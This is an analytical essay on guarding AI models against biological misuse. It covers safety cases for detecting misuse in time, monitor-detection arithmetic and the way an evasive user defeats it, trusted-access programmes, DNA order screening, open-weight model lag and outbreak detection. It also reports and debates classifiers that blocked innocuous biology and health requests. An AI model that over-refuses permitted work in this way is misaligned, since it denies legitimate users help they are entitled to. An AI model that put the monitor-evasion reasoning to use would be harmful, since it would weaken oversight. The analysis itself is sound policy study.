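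The three-month figure depends on how far below T the risk was when the safeguards failed, and therefore on the number of attempts and the damage from each success. It does not measure how long an attack takes. Suppose risk is 20 before the failure, rises by 10 a month afterwards and passes a limit of 50 after three months. If attempts are twice as common, risk starts at 40, rises by 20 a month and passes the same limit after two weeks. The one-month response is then too slow, even though each attempt takes as long as before. Lowering the limit to 30 in the original example also shortens the time available, to one month. AISI expects that some developers will need stricter limits.

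The simulation assumes that the rate of attempts stays the same after the failure. If news of the failure prompted new people to try, risk would rise faster.

### Limiting average risk or stopping one person

A developer can satisfy this safety case without identifying any attackers. If the limit in the table's example is 30, the safeguarded model meets it with a score of 24.5. But 10 attempts a year with an average success rate of 2.45 per cent still produce about one success every four years, and the most persistent fifth of novices, whom the calculation does not identify, each have an 8 per cent chance of success.

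The month allowed for repairs works the same way. If the yearly rate of risk stays below T throughout, the expected harm during that month is less than a twelfth of T. This limits average harm, but the two months to spare in the simulation won't exist in every case, because someone who was close to finishing when the safeguards failed might need only a few more days.

The hypothetical developer bans accounts and reports the worst cases to the authorities, but the calculation treats a ban only as more lost time and has no term for an arrest. Leaving out arrests probably overstates the risk, since police would stop some attempts. It also means the three-month result does not measure how quickly a company and the police could find a particular person.

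An earlier version of the argument does aim to stop the individual. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written mostly by Ryan Greenblatt, starts from a small team of people who are not top experts and who need a great deal of advice, probably at least hundreds of requests. Each request is another chance to notice them, and noticing one is enough to ban the user and inform the FBI. Greenblatt's example uses 100 requests and a monitor that catches each harmful one with a probability of only 5 per cent. The chance of catching the user at some point is:

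1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4 per cent

So a monitor that misses 19 harmful requests out of 20 could still catch nearly everyone who needs a lot of help. The result depends heavily on how many requests an attacker needs to make, since the same formula gives 79 per cent for 30 requests and 40 per cent for 10. Greenblatt thinks a few very good answers probably wouldn't help an attacker much, but says the conclusion might depend on this.

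The formula, like the arithmetic of repeated inspections, assumes that the chances of detection are independent. Redwood Research accepts that the approach would fail against a user who could evade the monitoring every time.

Even a 99.4 per cent success rate may be too low if there are many attackers. With 200 attackers, an average of 1.2 would get through, and the chance of at least one getting through is about 70 per cent. Greenblatt proposes a rule, set in advance, that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models, the company must shut down the service or make its monitoring substantially more reliable. On the example's numbers, if plots came one at a time and the company acted at once, the chance of anyone getting through before the fourth detection would be only about 2 per cent. It would be higher if many plots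 were under way at the same time.

The rule brings Greenblatt's version closer to the safety case, because both end in restricting access for everyone when the overall level of misuse looks too high. But only the individual version needs police who can act on a report before the person finishes.

### Anthropic's use of similar reasoning

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) follows similar reasoning to the safety case but uses numbers differently. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the report while introducing stronger protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It expected non-experts to need dozens of requests over weeks if not months, so it concentrated on quickly noticing and correcting failures that would give someone reliable help over a long period. The company wrote that it could often adjust its filters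 in 1 to 10 days, while a fundamental weakness might take weeks to months to fix. Filter adjustments would fit easily within the safety case's month, but fixing a fundamental weakness might not. A developer following the safety case would then have to restrict access until the fix was ready.

Anthropic declined to calculate the risk because it considered confident quantitative statements about catastrophic harm from this source "not currently feasible". Instead, it set the qualitative aim of putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to such harm. This choice is defensible given the evidence, but without a numerical limit, nobody can work out how long the company has before the risk becomes unacceptable, so Anthropic cannot show that it responds fast enough.

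Anthropic was also unsure about the premise, because a person might get much of the benefit from a short exchange and do the rest of the work without the model. It had no confident view on how likely this was, but reasoned that someone with months to spend would gain far more from continuing advice. It provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis, while noting that its protection against them was weaker.

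Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) keeps the premise that preparing an attack takes months and uses it to rank failures, giving lower priority to those that are brief or that make the model's answers worse. It sets no standard response time. The time now depends on factors such as how widely known a weakness is and how much a repair would disrupt legitimate users. Anthropic also gave less priority to reviewing past conversations for signs of failure, because it had not found the results "actionable enough". It still pays outside researchers to report weaknesses and contracts with firms that look for signs of them online. The lower priority for reviews is still a little worrying for the argument, because a developer can respond within weeks only to failures it knows about.

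Some gaps last much longer than weeks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's blocking filters did not cover contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 until April 2026. This gap was less severe than the complete failure in the simulation because it affected contractors and not the general public.

Once a developer decides to restrict access, it can do so very quickly. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers to comply. The government's concern seems to have been cybersecurity, not biology. Bove (2026) reported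 in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later. By then the company had trained an improved filter to block the reported behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

This removes one doubt about the safety case, because restricting access took hours and the example allows a month. A harder question is whether a company would restrict access without an order. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow weakness was no reason to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. The objection is compatible with the safety case, which would call for withdrawal only if the estimated risk was heading above T and repairs had not brought it down. But a developer following the safety case would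 have to accept the same disruption voluntarily, based on its own forecast and possibly before anyone had been harmed.

In the same statement, Anthropic wrote that probably no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance to misuse, and that the company relies partly on monitoring to "quickly detect and shut down any successful attacks". If so, every developer that offers a capable model widely depends to some extent on noticing failures in time, whether or not it has calculated how much time it has.

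### Faster harm and uncertain numbers

Clymer and colleagues state that their argument does not cover harm that develops quickly. If a complete failure of the safeguards let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a one-month response would be too slow, and they leave such threats to future work. They also say that their kind of safety case is hard to justify when a small number of requests is enough to cause harm. The argument for detecting misuse in time therefore assumes that causing harm takes months of work with the model, and the safety case does not show this.

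The restriction to novices also matters because the hypothetical developer has to show that its model adds no serious risk except by helping them. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. "Could support" falls well short of showing that anyone planned an attack, but a developer could hardly leave scientists out of its analysis after such a case. Scientists may need less help than novices, or different help, so a calculation based on how long novices take would not show how much time the developer has to respond.

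The risk estimate also depends on uncertain inputs. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It multiplies the number of attempts, the average chance of success and the damage, so if all three were three times too high, or all three were three times too low, the risk estimate would be wrong by a factor of 27. Later work has not supplied the missing numbers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies attack frequency, chance of success and harm in much the same way, but gives no biological values for frequency or harm. Evidence on safeguards is also thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its November update on technical safeguards, notes that models and the ways people deploy them change so fast that it is difficult to collect systematic data on how well safeguards work.

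A developer that responded to all this by choosing pessimistic values throughout could raise false alarms. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative estimates risk "crying wolf" and would burden companies unnecessarily. False alarms could also make the fallback less credible, because a company that had twice withdrawn a model for no good reason would presumably be slower to do it a third time.

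Their main reply is that "an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model at all". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* is more cautious. It describes its models as valuable for making comparisons and prompting scrutiny of particular values, but recommends against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

The two positions can be reconciled. A developer can learn from the simulation, without trusting the three-month figure, that the time available depends on how many people are trying, so it should look for signs that attempts are increasing. But it needs to trust that figure, or a better-supported one, before telling the public that a one-month response is fast enough.

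## The case for restricting access in advance

A company that doubts its estimate of how long it has to respond can decide whether to allow a request before the model answers instead of afterwards. People who favour this would reserve the most dangerous kinds of biological help for vetted users in trusted access programmes.

### Why a warning may not be enough

Closing an account stops further help, but the user keeps whatever the model has supplied. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, contains two examples from outside biology. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform ran on local computers with a different model, so the ban ended only the design work. In Yemen, a group developing guided weapons had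 already built simulation tools that did not need Claude by the time Anthropic banned the group.

The Yemeni case also gives some support to detection. After a rocket test that apparently failed, members of the group returned to Claude within hours to ask why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. A late ban can still do some good if the user needs more help, so the argument from irreversibility is strongest where a few answers would be enough.

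An alarm may also be too ambiguous to act on, because legitimate and harmful research can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose developers must grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Asking the scientists might not reveal the research's purpose. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed their work was basic or defensive, according to Anthropic's threat report.

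A company that vets users in advance can withhold a capability until applicants show that their work is legitimate. If it reviews conversations afterwards instead, the company itself has to gather grounds for suspecting a user, which adds to its monitoring latency.

Monitoring also fails if the response alone takes longer than the time left after the first observable act, even if the act is recognized instantly. Clymer and colleagues left this kind of fast-developing harm out of their safety case. Here the argument for restricting access applies only to the kinds of help that would leave so little time, so it can't justify restricting biology as a whole.

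Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a June 2026 guest post by an anonymous biologist, disputes the premise. The author argues that AI capabilities and biology both advance gradually, which allows a "measured, responsive approach", and that slow experiments limit progress in biology however intelligent the model is. If that also holds for attackers, they would still have a lot of work to do after the model had helped them, which would give a monitor more time. But the author's examples come from drug development and do not show how much time would remain in the worst cases.

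### Deciding before delivery

Three measures let someone make the decision before a user receives anything. The table compares them with later review.

| Measure | When the decision comes | What it is based on | Who bears the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time blocking | Before the answer reaches the user | The request and the draft answer | The user, who waits slightly longer or gets a weaker model's answer |
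| Trusted access | Before the user can reach the capability | Identity, institution and stated purpose | The applicant, until the company approves |
| DNA order screening | Before the supplier delivers the order | The ordered sequence and the customer | The buyer |
| Later review | After the user has the answer | A pattern of use over time | No user waits, but the public bears the risk in the meantime |

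If someone refuses a harmful request or order, the time they took to check it doesn't affect safety. A supplier could examine a DNA order for a month without giving an attacker any advantage, whereas a month spent reviewing a conversation after it has taken place is time in which someone could act on it. But nearly everyone delayed by a slow advance check is doing legitimate work.

The measures also complement each other. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, recommends using several imperfect safeguards that fail independently. A company that blocks requests in real time still needs to review them over time, because review can reveal a pattern across many requests.

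### Claude Fable 5 and wrongly blocked work

In 2025, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses. Anthropic blocked much more when it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public in June 2026. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, passed almost all biology questions to a less capable model.

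Anthropic based the restriction on its own capability assessments, which indicated that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give a malicious user significant uplift. It also argued that the realistic alternative was to develop a more precise filter first, which would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

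Users immediately noticed that the safeguards also blocked harmless requests, and Claburn (2026) reported their complaints in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. The anonymous biologist complained that the safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and warned that biology would suffer badly if every later model had the same limits.

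On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower filter. It had rewritten the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the changes cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Most of the benefit went to health questions, teaching and clinical work. The update did least for professional biology research and drug development, where researchers probably had the most to gain. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for such professional work.

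None of Anthropic's published figures gives the rate of wrongful blocking. At launch, according to Claburn, the company put the share of sessions in which any safeguard triggered at under 5 per cent on average, which includes correct blocks and subjects other than biology. The 85 per cent is a reduction from an unstated starting point. A help page from Anthropic lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but gives no number. (Partly for that reason, the company charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has produced any output, so a wrongly blocked user can pay for a refusal.)

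Even a published false-positive rate would depend on what counts as a mistake. Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on content outside the filter's intended scope, and it deliberately includes dual-use research, which could serve good or harmful ends, in that scope. By this definition, sending a vaccine researcher's virology question to the weaker model is not a false positive, even though the researcher loses the stronger model's help.

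A rough calculation shows why a company might accept many such losses. Let q be the chance that a request would contribute to serious harm, D the size of that harm, s the share of it that a refusal would prevent, and C the cost of refusing a legitimate user. Blocking does more good than harm when:

q × s × D > (1 − q) × C

If D is a million times C and a refusal would prevent all of the harm (s = 1), blocking is worthwhile when more than about one request in a million would contribute to serious harm. A company that blocked requests at this threshold would refuse about a million legitimate ones for each harmful one. This example uses invented numbers, but it shows how someone can support very broad blocking while believing that almost every user is honest.

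Critics can use the same calculation to argue against the policy, because C may be much larger than the annoyance of a refused question. The anonymous biologist thinks that frontier models could save millions of lives through biology. If so, delaying research would also lead to deaths. A company will block too much if it counts only the harm from misuse.

The author also doubts the evidence for q and D, because outsiders cannot inspect the tests behind Anthropic's claims of danger. To judge the company's competence, the author examined BioMysteryBench, a separate Anthropic benchmark for data analysis in biology, and reported several errors. For example, one question asked which human organ a dataset came from, although its genes were from mice. The author admits that some of these criticisms may be mistaken and that the unseen tests could be fine.

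Mistakes in a data-analysis benchmark are weak evidence about whether Fable 5 is dangerous. The complaint about outside inspection of Anthropic's tests is stronger, because Anthropic is asking a whole profession to accept a burden based on its own results. Publishing these tests in full might be unwise, but qualified outsiders could examine them in private. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes a similar arrangement, in which government-licensed auditors enforce safeguards against outcomes that the government defines. It also warns that excessive regulation could slow biomedical innovation.

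### Trusted access and the power to refuse

In its September report, Anthropic concluded that "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities" is through trusted user programmes. It based this on five cases of scientists, none of whom it accused of intending harm. Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause catastrophes. It judged that no classifier could reliably infer an expert's intentions from highly technical requests, so a classifier alone could not both allow the benefits and prevent the harm.

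This is a good argument against relying on filters alone, but "the only safe way" is a stronger claim. Knowing who a scientist is and where they work does not reveal what they intend, as the history of Biopreparat suggests. Anthropic's own, broader proposal would keep filters on the most dangerous content, use information about accounts and institutions to check that users are legitimate, and retain enough data to identify misuse. Trusted access would still depend on someone noticing misuse in time, but among a smaller group of users whose names and employers the company knows.

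Anthropic now runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to several Claude models with safeguards that allow more biology work. Its most capable model for biology, described on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, is available only to vetted organisations. As recently as August, when *Expanding support for scientists* announced a plan for academic laboratories, the company still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its less capable Opus class.

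OpenAI has two levels of access. For its ordinary models, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to prove their identity and show that the research fits their institutional mission. Customers may use the programme only for purposes OpenAI has approved. They must also commit to reporting suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and have controls against insider threats and a named person to oversee them. This gives OpenAI a second set of observers, who know the researchers and can see their work outside the chat window. If these observers notice and report a problem promptly, monitoring latency could be much shorter than for a company watching anonymous accounts.

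The more restricted level is GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), to use it an organisation must be doing legitimate research with clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI launched the model on 16 April for qualified enterprise customers in the United States and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. Qualified laboratories outside the United States therefore had to wait almost five months for access, regardless of their conduct.

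The Frontier Model Forum's paper gives only a baseline for Google. In July 2025, the safety frameworks of all member companies included training models to refuse harmful requests and automatically monitoring their inputs and outputs. The Forum still classed identity checks for particular capabilities as experimental or proposed. The paper does not establish how Google now treats biologists who want more than its general safeguards allow.

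Programmes like these give companies considerable power over science. OpenAI decides which research has a clear public benefit, and it can suspend or end a customer's trusted access without a refund, "in its sole discretion". A university with a compliance office can probably meet the conditions more easily than a small laboratory or an independent researcher. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that checking credentials reliably is complex and may create barriers for legitimate users.

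Defenders of trusted access reply that controlled access is already common in research, for example in human genomics, which the Forum sees as a precedent. NTI's *Risky Business* likewise suggested that developers of specialised biological design tools restrict them to legitimate users. Defenders also argue that vetting lets companies offer more help than they could safely give to everyone. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that frontier AI should give defenders a meaningful advantage, and OpenAI offers advanced capabilities to vetted partners building defences against biological threats.

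These replies justify restricting access, but they don't show that a private company should decide who gets it. Public eligibility standards and a right to outside review would answer much of the objection without opening the capability to everyone.

### When another model will answer

A refusal achieves little if the user can get equivalent help from another model. In the calculation above, this lowers s, the share of the harm that a refusal would prevent. If s falls from 1 to 0.1, the threshold for blocking rises from about one harmful request in a million to one in 100,000. If s is zero, blocking prevents no harm and still denies help to legitimate users.

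The anonymous biologist believes that, because of Chinese models, American regulation would delay access to frontier capabilities by less than a year. The Frontier Model Forum accepts the general point, writing that safeguards on one company's models "may eventually become obsolete" if other developers train equally capable models without them.

Restrictions could still be useful during the delay, especially if governments used the time to strengthen other defences. They are also more valuable for capabilities only the leading models have than for help that is already widely available. Anthropic's policy of passing dual-use requests to a weaker model instead of refusing all help partly reflects this distinction. But a company that follows this reasoning should relax its limits as other models catch up.

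### Screening DNA orders

Checks on physical materials do not depend on which AI model someone used, or whether they used one. Many biologists order synthetic DNA from specialist suppliers. A supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with sequences of concern and checks that the customer is legitimate before filling the order. Most buyers have ordinary research purposes, so the objections about delay and mistaken refusals also apply to screening, although a supplier can examine a specific sequence rather than just a conversation.

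Screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the mid-2000s, when private groups developed screening software for gene synthesis companies. In April 2024, the federal government issued a framework that made screening a condition of research funding by requiring recipients of federal life sciences money to buy from suppliers that followed it (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

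The replacement came on 5 November 2026. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a research-training organisation, describes a move from suppliers vouching for themselves to government verification. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify screening organisations, and the health department will publish a list of suppliers that meet the requirements. These suppliers must send applicable orders to a verified screener, check who their customers are, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. Once the purchasing rules take effect, recipients of federal life sciences funding covered by the policy will have to use suppliers on the list.

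The policy still works through federal funding and does not impose a general legal duty on every seller and buyer. Congress is considering a bill on the security of DNA and RNA synthesis, which was introduced on 31 August and referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026).

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding biosecurity rules, including rules for synthetic DNA, as part of a draft Biotech Act. The Act needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states to become law. The UK government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024.

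Mandatory screening has unusually broad support from the companies it would affect. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation helped organise, calls on legislators to require it. The signatories include leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The manufacturers' leaders signed even though their companies would bear most of the costs, while AI companies have an obvious interest in a safeguard paid for mainly by another industry.

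The American policy also addresses part of the complaint about private power, because a public body will set the screening standard and anyone will be able to see which suppliers meet it. AI companies, by contrast, still largely write their own rules for trusted access. Suppliers must also report flagged orders, so screening can both stop a delivery and alert the authorities while the buyer is still waiting for the material.

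## The case for outbreak detection and public health response

Misuse monitoring and DNA order screening both depend on a company seeing what a customer is doing. People who favor outbreak detection expect some attackers' preparations to go unnoticed until people fall ill, so they would put most of the effort into finding outbreaks early and limiting the harm.

AI could also make preparations for an attack harder to notice. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that AI shortens the development of capabilities that once took years of specialised expertise and costly laboratories. If so, projects would be smaller and shorter, and police and intelligence agencies would have fewer chances to discover them.

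### Models that no company can monitor

The best argument for this view is that no company can monitor an open-weight model. As The Decoder points out, people can host these models privately without sending any data back to the developer.

AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) explains that the effectiveness of built-in safeguards is harder to guarantee once a model's weights are public. The developer also cannot withdraw the model.

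Honest users value the same features. A hospital might want a model that keeps patient data on its own computers. The Decoder also lists lower costs and independence from a provider that could change or shut down the model. A ban on open-weight models would take these benefits from everyone.

The argument shows only that no AI company will see the requests. DNA suppliers and the police may still notice what the person buys or whom they contact.

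### How far open-weight models trail

At the end of 2026, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed ones in general capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each leading open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. The research group Epoch AI, using its own capability index, found an average lag of four months in early 2026.

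The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) used a different index and found a gap at the upper end of the 4-to-7-month range.

The evidence for biology is much thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes one Chinese open-weight model as only a few months behind the frontier on cyber and biology tasks. The article relays a TechCrunch report on work by the non-profit SaferAI. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives a general lag of about four months, and infers that even strong safeguards on closed models protect for only a limited time.

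These figures may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on those with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months on those with public ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data. The figures will have changed since, but the difference is a good reason not to treat any single estimate as precise.

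### The lag as time to prepare

When a closed model first reaches a worrying capability, governments can expect an open-weight model to reach it some months later. In the meantime, they can test what the closed model can do, give vetted defenders access to it and improve their outbreak plans. This period starts when the closed model is released, even if no one has begun to prepare.

Raschka's two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro show how little time a government can have to respond. It was 93 days behind the closed model on 3 December, but only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The shorter figure matters here because anyone could download the model from then on. A government that had spent six weeks testing the closed model would have had 22 days left to act on the results before the release.

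Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A developer that warned the government while a model was still private would give the government more time to prepare. Releasing the most capable biology models only to vetted users also buys time, unless it leads open-weight developers to catch up sooner.

Even with a head start, a few months is not enough to build a national detection system, so a country that waits for a dangerous capability to appear before it starts building will almost certainly be too late for that capability. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want next-day sequencing of priority samples across most of the United States within five years, about 28 times as long as 64 days. The lag is therefore mainly useful for adapting a system that already exists. They call this a "warm start", which means beginning a response with data, laboratories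 and contracts already in place.

### Detection against spread

Misuse monitoring is in time if someone can recognise a plot and stop it before the attack. Outbreak detection starts after that has failed, so success means fewer people falling ill. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call the relevant delay the "detection interval", the time between a biological threat emerging and someone knowing enough about it to act. Detection has no single deadline after which it fails, but every delay adds to the harm.

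If cases double every d units of time, then:

cases when the response takes effect = initial cases × 2^((detection interval + response time) / d)

The table compares a slow outbreak with a fast one. Both begin with 10 cases, and the response takes 10 units in each. All the numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary.

| Doubling time | Cases if detection takes 20 units | Cases if detection takes 10 units | Cases avoided |
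|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 units | 640 | 160 | 480 |

Detecting the outbreak 10 units earlier halves the number of cases in the slow outbreak and cuts it by three-quarters in the fast one. Early detection therefore matters more in the fast outbreak, but it is also harder to achieve. To hold the fast outbreak to 80 cases, detection and response together would have to take 15 units instead of 30. The response takes 10 units, which leaves 5 for detection, a quarter of the time available in the slow outbreak.

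The example assumes steady doubling and a response that stops all spread at once. Real outbreaks slow down as people change their behaviour or become immune, and most responses only reduce transmission. But the formula correctly shows that a day lost in meetings allows as much spread as a day lost in the laboratory, a point planners can easily neglect.

### From sample to result

Wastewater monitoring looks for genetic material from microbes in sewage, so it doesn't have to wait for people to see a doctor. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic that the virus was detectable in wastewater four to seven days before a corresponding surge in clinical cases. For a disease that doubled every week, acting that much earlier would mean between a third and a half fewer cases. (This is a lead over clinical data, and says nothing about how long the laboratory took.)

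They give a time from sample to judgement only for air sampling. BioWatch, a federal air-sampling programme that began in 2003, takes 12 to 36 hours after capturing an agent to determine whether there is a public health threat.

Testing travellers can give early notice of a disease spreading abroad. The Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance programme tests aircraft wastewater and nasal samples from volunteers at American airports. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention announced in January 2026 that the programme had passed one million participants (CDC, 2026).

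The speed of CDC's traveler-based surveillance depends on the test. PCR, which checks for the genetic material of selected microbes, gives results within days, according to an interview published by ASTHO, an association of American state health officials. An older CDC diagram, *Traveler-based SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance Overview*, shows PCR on the second day. Sequencing, which reads the genetic material and can reveal a new variant, takes about a week and a half, and usually less than two weeks.

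Publication can add to this delay. CDC updates its *Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance Data* page every Friday, so the public waits an average of three and a half days to see a result that arrives at a random time. The agency's staff can presumably act sooner.

The programme can still be ahead of other sources. Mega Doctor News reports that the programme published the first two detections of a new influenza variant seven days before the next public sequence. This is a single example, and an agency promoting its programme would choose a favourable one. Still, a week is a useful lead for a fast-spreading disease.

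Laboratories that sequence patient samples can work much faster in an emergency. On 10 January 2020, China's disease control agency shared the first whole genomes of the COVID-19 virus through GISAID, an international database, within 48 hours of obtaining the first sequences. The next-day goal that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues proposed would make similar speed routine for priority samples.

### From result to decision

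A fast result is of little use if officials take weeks to act on it. China reported the new virus to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 31 December 2019. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, 30 days after the report and 20 days after laboratories around the world could read the genome.

International rules require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. A slow assessment can therefore delay the warning without breaching the 24-hour limit. Governments also have economic and political reasons to delay reporting.

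South Korea and the United States offer the clearest comparison of decision times. Both detected their first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020, and both had laboratories that could develop a test. South Korea already had emergency procedures for authorising tests, and by mid-February it was running about 20,000 a day. American clinical and academic laboratories needed emergency authorisation to use their own tests on patients until regulators relaxed the policy in late February. Meanwhile, the only authorised test was giving invalid results. South Korea contained its first outbreak without a national lockdown.

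Sherwood-Randall and colleagues attribute the difference to institutions. This explanation is convincing for testing, but it probably does not account for the whole difference in outcomes, because South Korea also traced contacts and treated cases under a broader strategy.

They propose making more of the decisions in advance. Wastewater results would trigger specific actions, such as more testing for a particular disease. A trust fund would release emergency money automatically once an outbreak crossed a set threshold, and laboratories would already have contracts to expand their work. They also want the government to set a maximum delay for detection, measured relative to when clinical cases appear. That limit would be the closest thing in public health to the IAEA's timeliness goals, though they leave the number to the government.

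### Vaccines and treatments

The best-known target for medical countermeasures is the 100 Days Mission, which the G7 governments backed in 2021. Its goal is to have safe and effective vaccines, treatments and tests within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The 2022 US National Biodefense Strategy set the same target for vaccines, and a target of 130 days for making enough for the American population. For treatments, its targets were 90 days to repurpose an existing drug and 180 days to develop a new one.

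These are ambitious targets. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, nearly 11 months after the genome became public, a record by a wide margin. To help meet such targets, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend prototype vaccines for high-priority virus families, standing arrangements for clinical trials, and a reserve of private manufacturing capacity that the government could call on in an emergency.

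Even a vaccine that arrived on time would not contain a fast outbreak by itself. If cases doubled every 10 days, they would grow about a thousandfold in 100 days. If testing, isolation and protective equipment lengthened the doubling time to 25 days, the increase would be 16-fold. These early measures therefore largely determine how many people are still uninfected when the vaccine arrives. Early detection allows both the measures and the 100-day vaccine timeline to start sooner.

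### Deterrence by resilience

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also think a well-prepared country would be attacked less often. "Deterrence by resilience" means reducing an adversary's confidence that a biological attack would succeed, spread or bring any strategic advantage. The strategy combines prevention, detection, attribution (working out who was responsible), readiness, response and recovery.

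Proponents favour outbreak detection and public health response because the threat of punishment is weak when nobody knows whom to punish. It took nearly twenty years to attribute the 1979 Sverdlovsk outbreak to a laboratory accident, and investigators did not name a culprit for the 2001 letter attacks until 2008. CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, likewise reported from a workshop that the usual means of deterring attacks would not be enough in biology (CGSR, 2026).

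The idea that a quick public health response deters attacks is most persuasive when the attacker is a government seeking a military or political advantage, since it has less reason to attack a country that would recover quickly. It is much less persuasive when the attacker wants to cause harm for its own sake, or would count even a contained outbreak as a success. Deterrence is also hard to measure, as the IAEA found with nuclear inspections. But a quick response saves lives even if it deters nobody.

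### Cost, false alarms and diseases that do not spread

A permanent detection system costs money every year, including the many years when nothing happens. The US government spent about $500 million on its wastewater system between 2021 and 2024, and wider use of sequencing would cost more. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that funding surges in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, which suggests that legislators find objections to the cost persuasive once the danger seems to have passed.

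Outbreak detection costs little compared with the losses from a pandemic. COVID-19 caused at least 7 million reported deaths, and the International Monetary Fund estimated the lost global output at $13.8 trillion through 2024. If a pandemic on that scale came once a century, the average loss would be $138 billion a year. A system costing $1 billion a year would pay for itself by preventing about 0.7 per cent of that loss, before counting any lives saved. The once-a-century figure is an assumption, and a full comparison would include the cost of the response as well as detection. Most of the benefit would go to other countries, so any one government has a reason to spend too little.

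This calculation does not depend on AI. Natural outbreaks will continue whatever happens to AI models, so money spent on detecting them is unlikely to be wasted even if the risk of AI-assisted attacks turns out to be small. Company monitoring of AI users has no comparable second use. This difference substantially favors the public health view when the evidence on AI is so uncertain.

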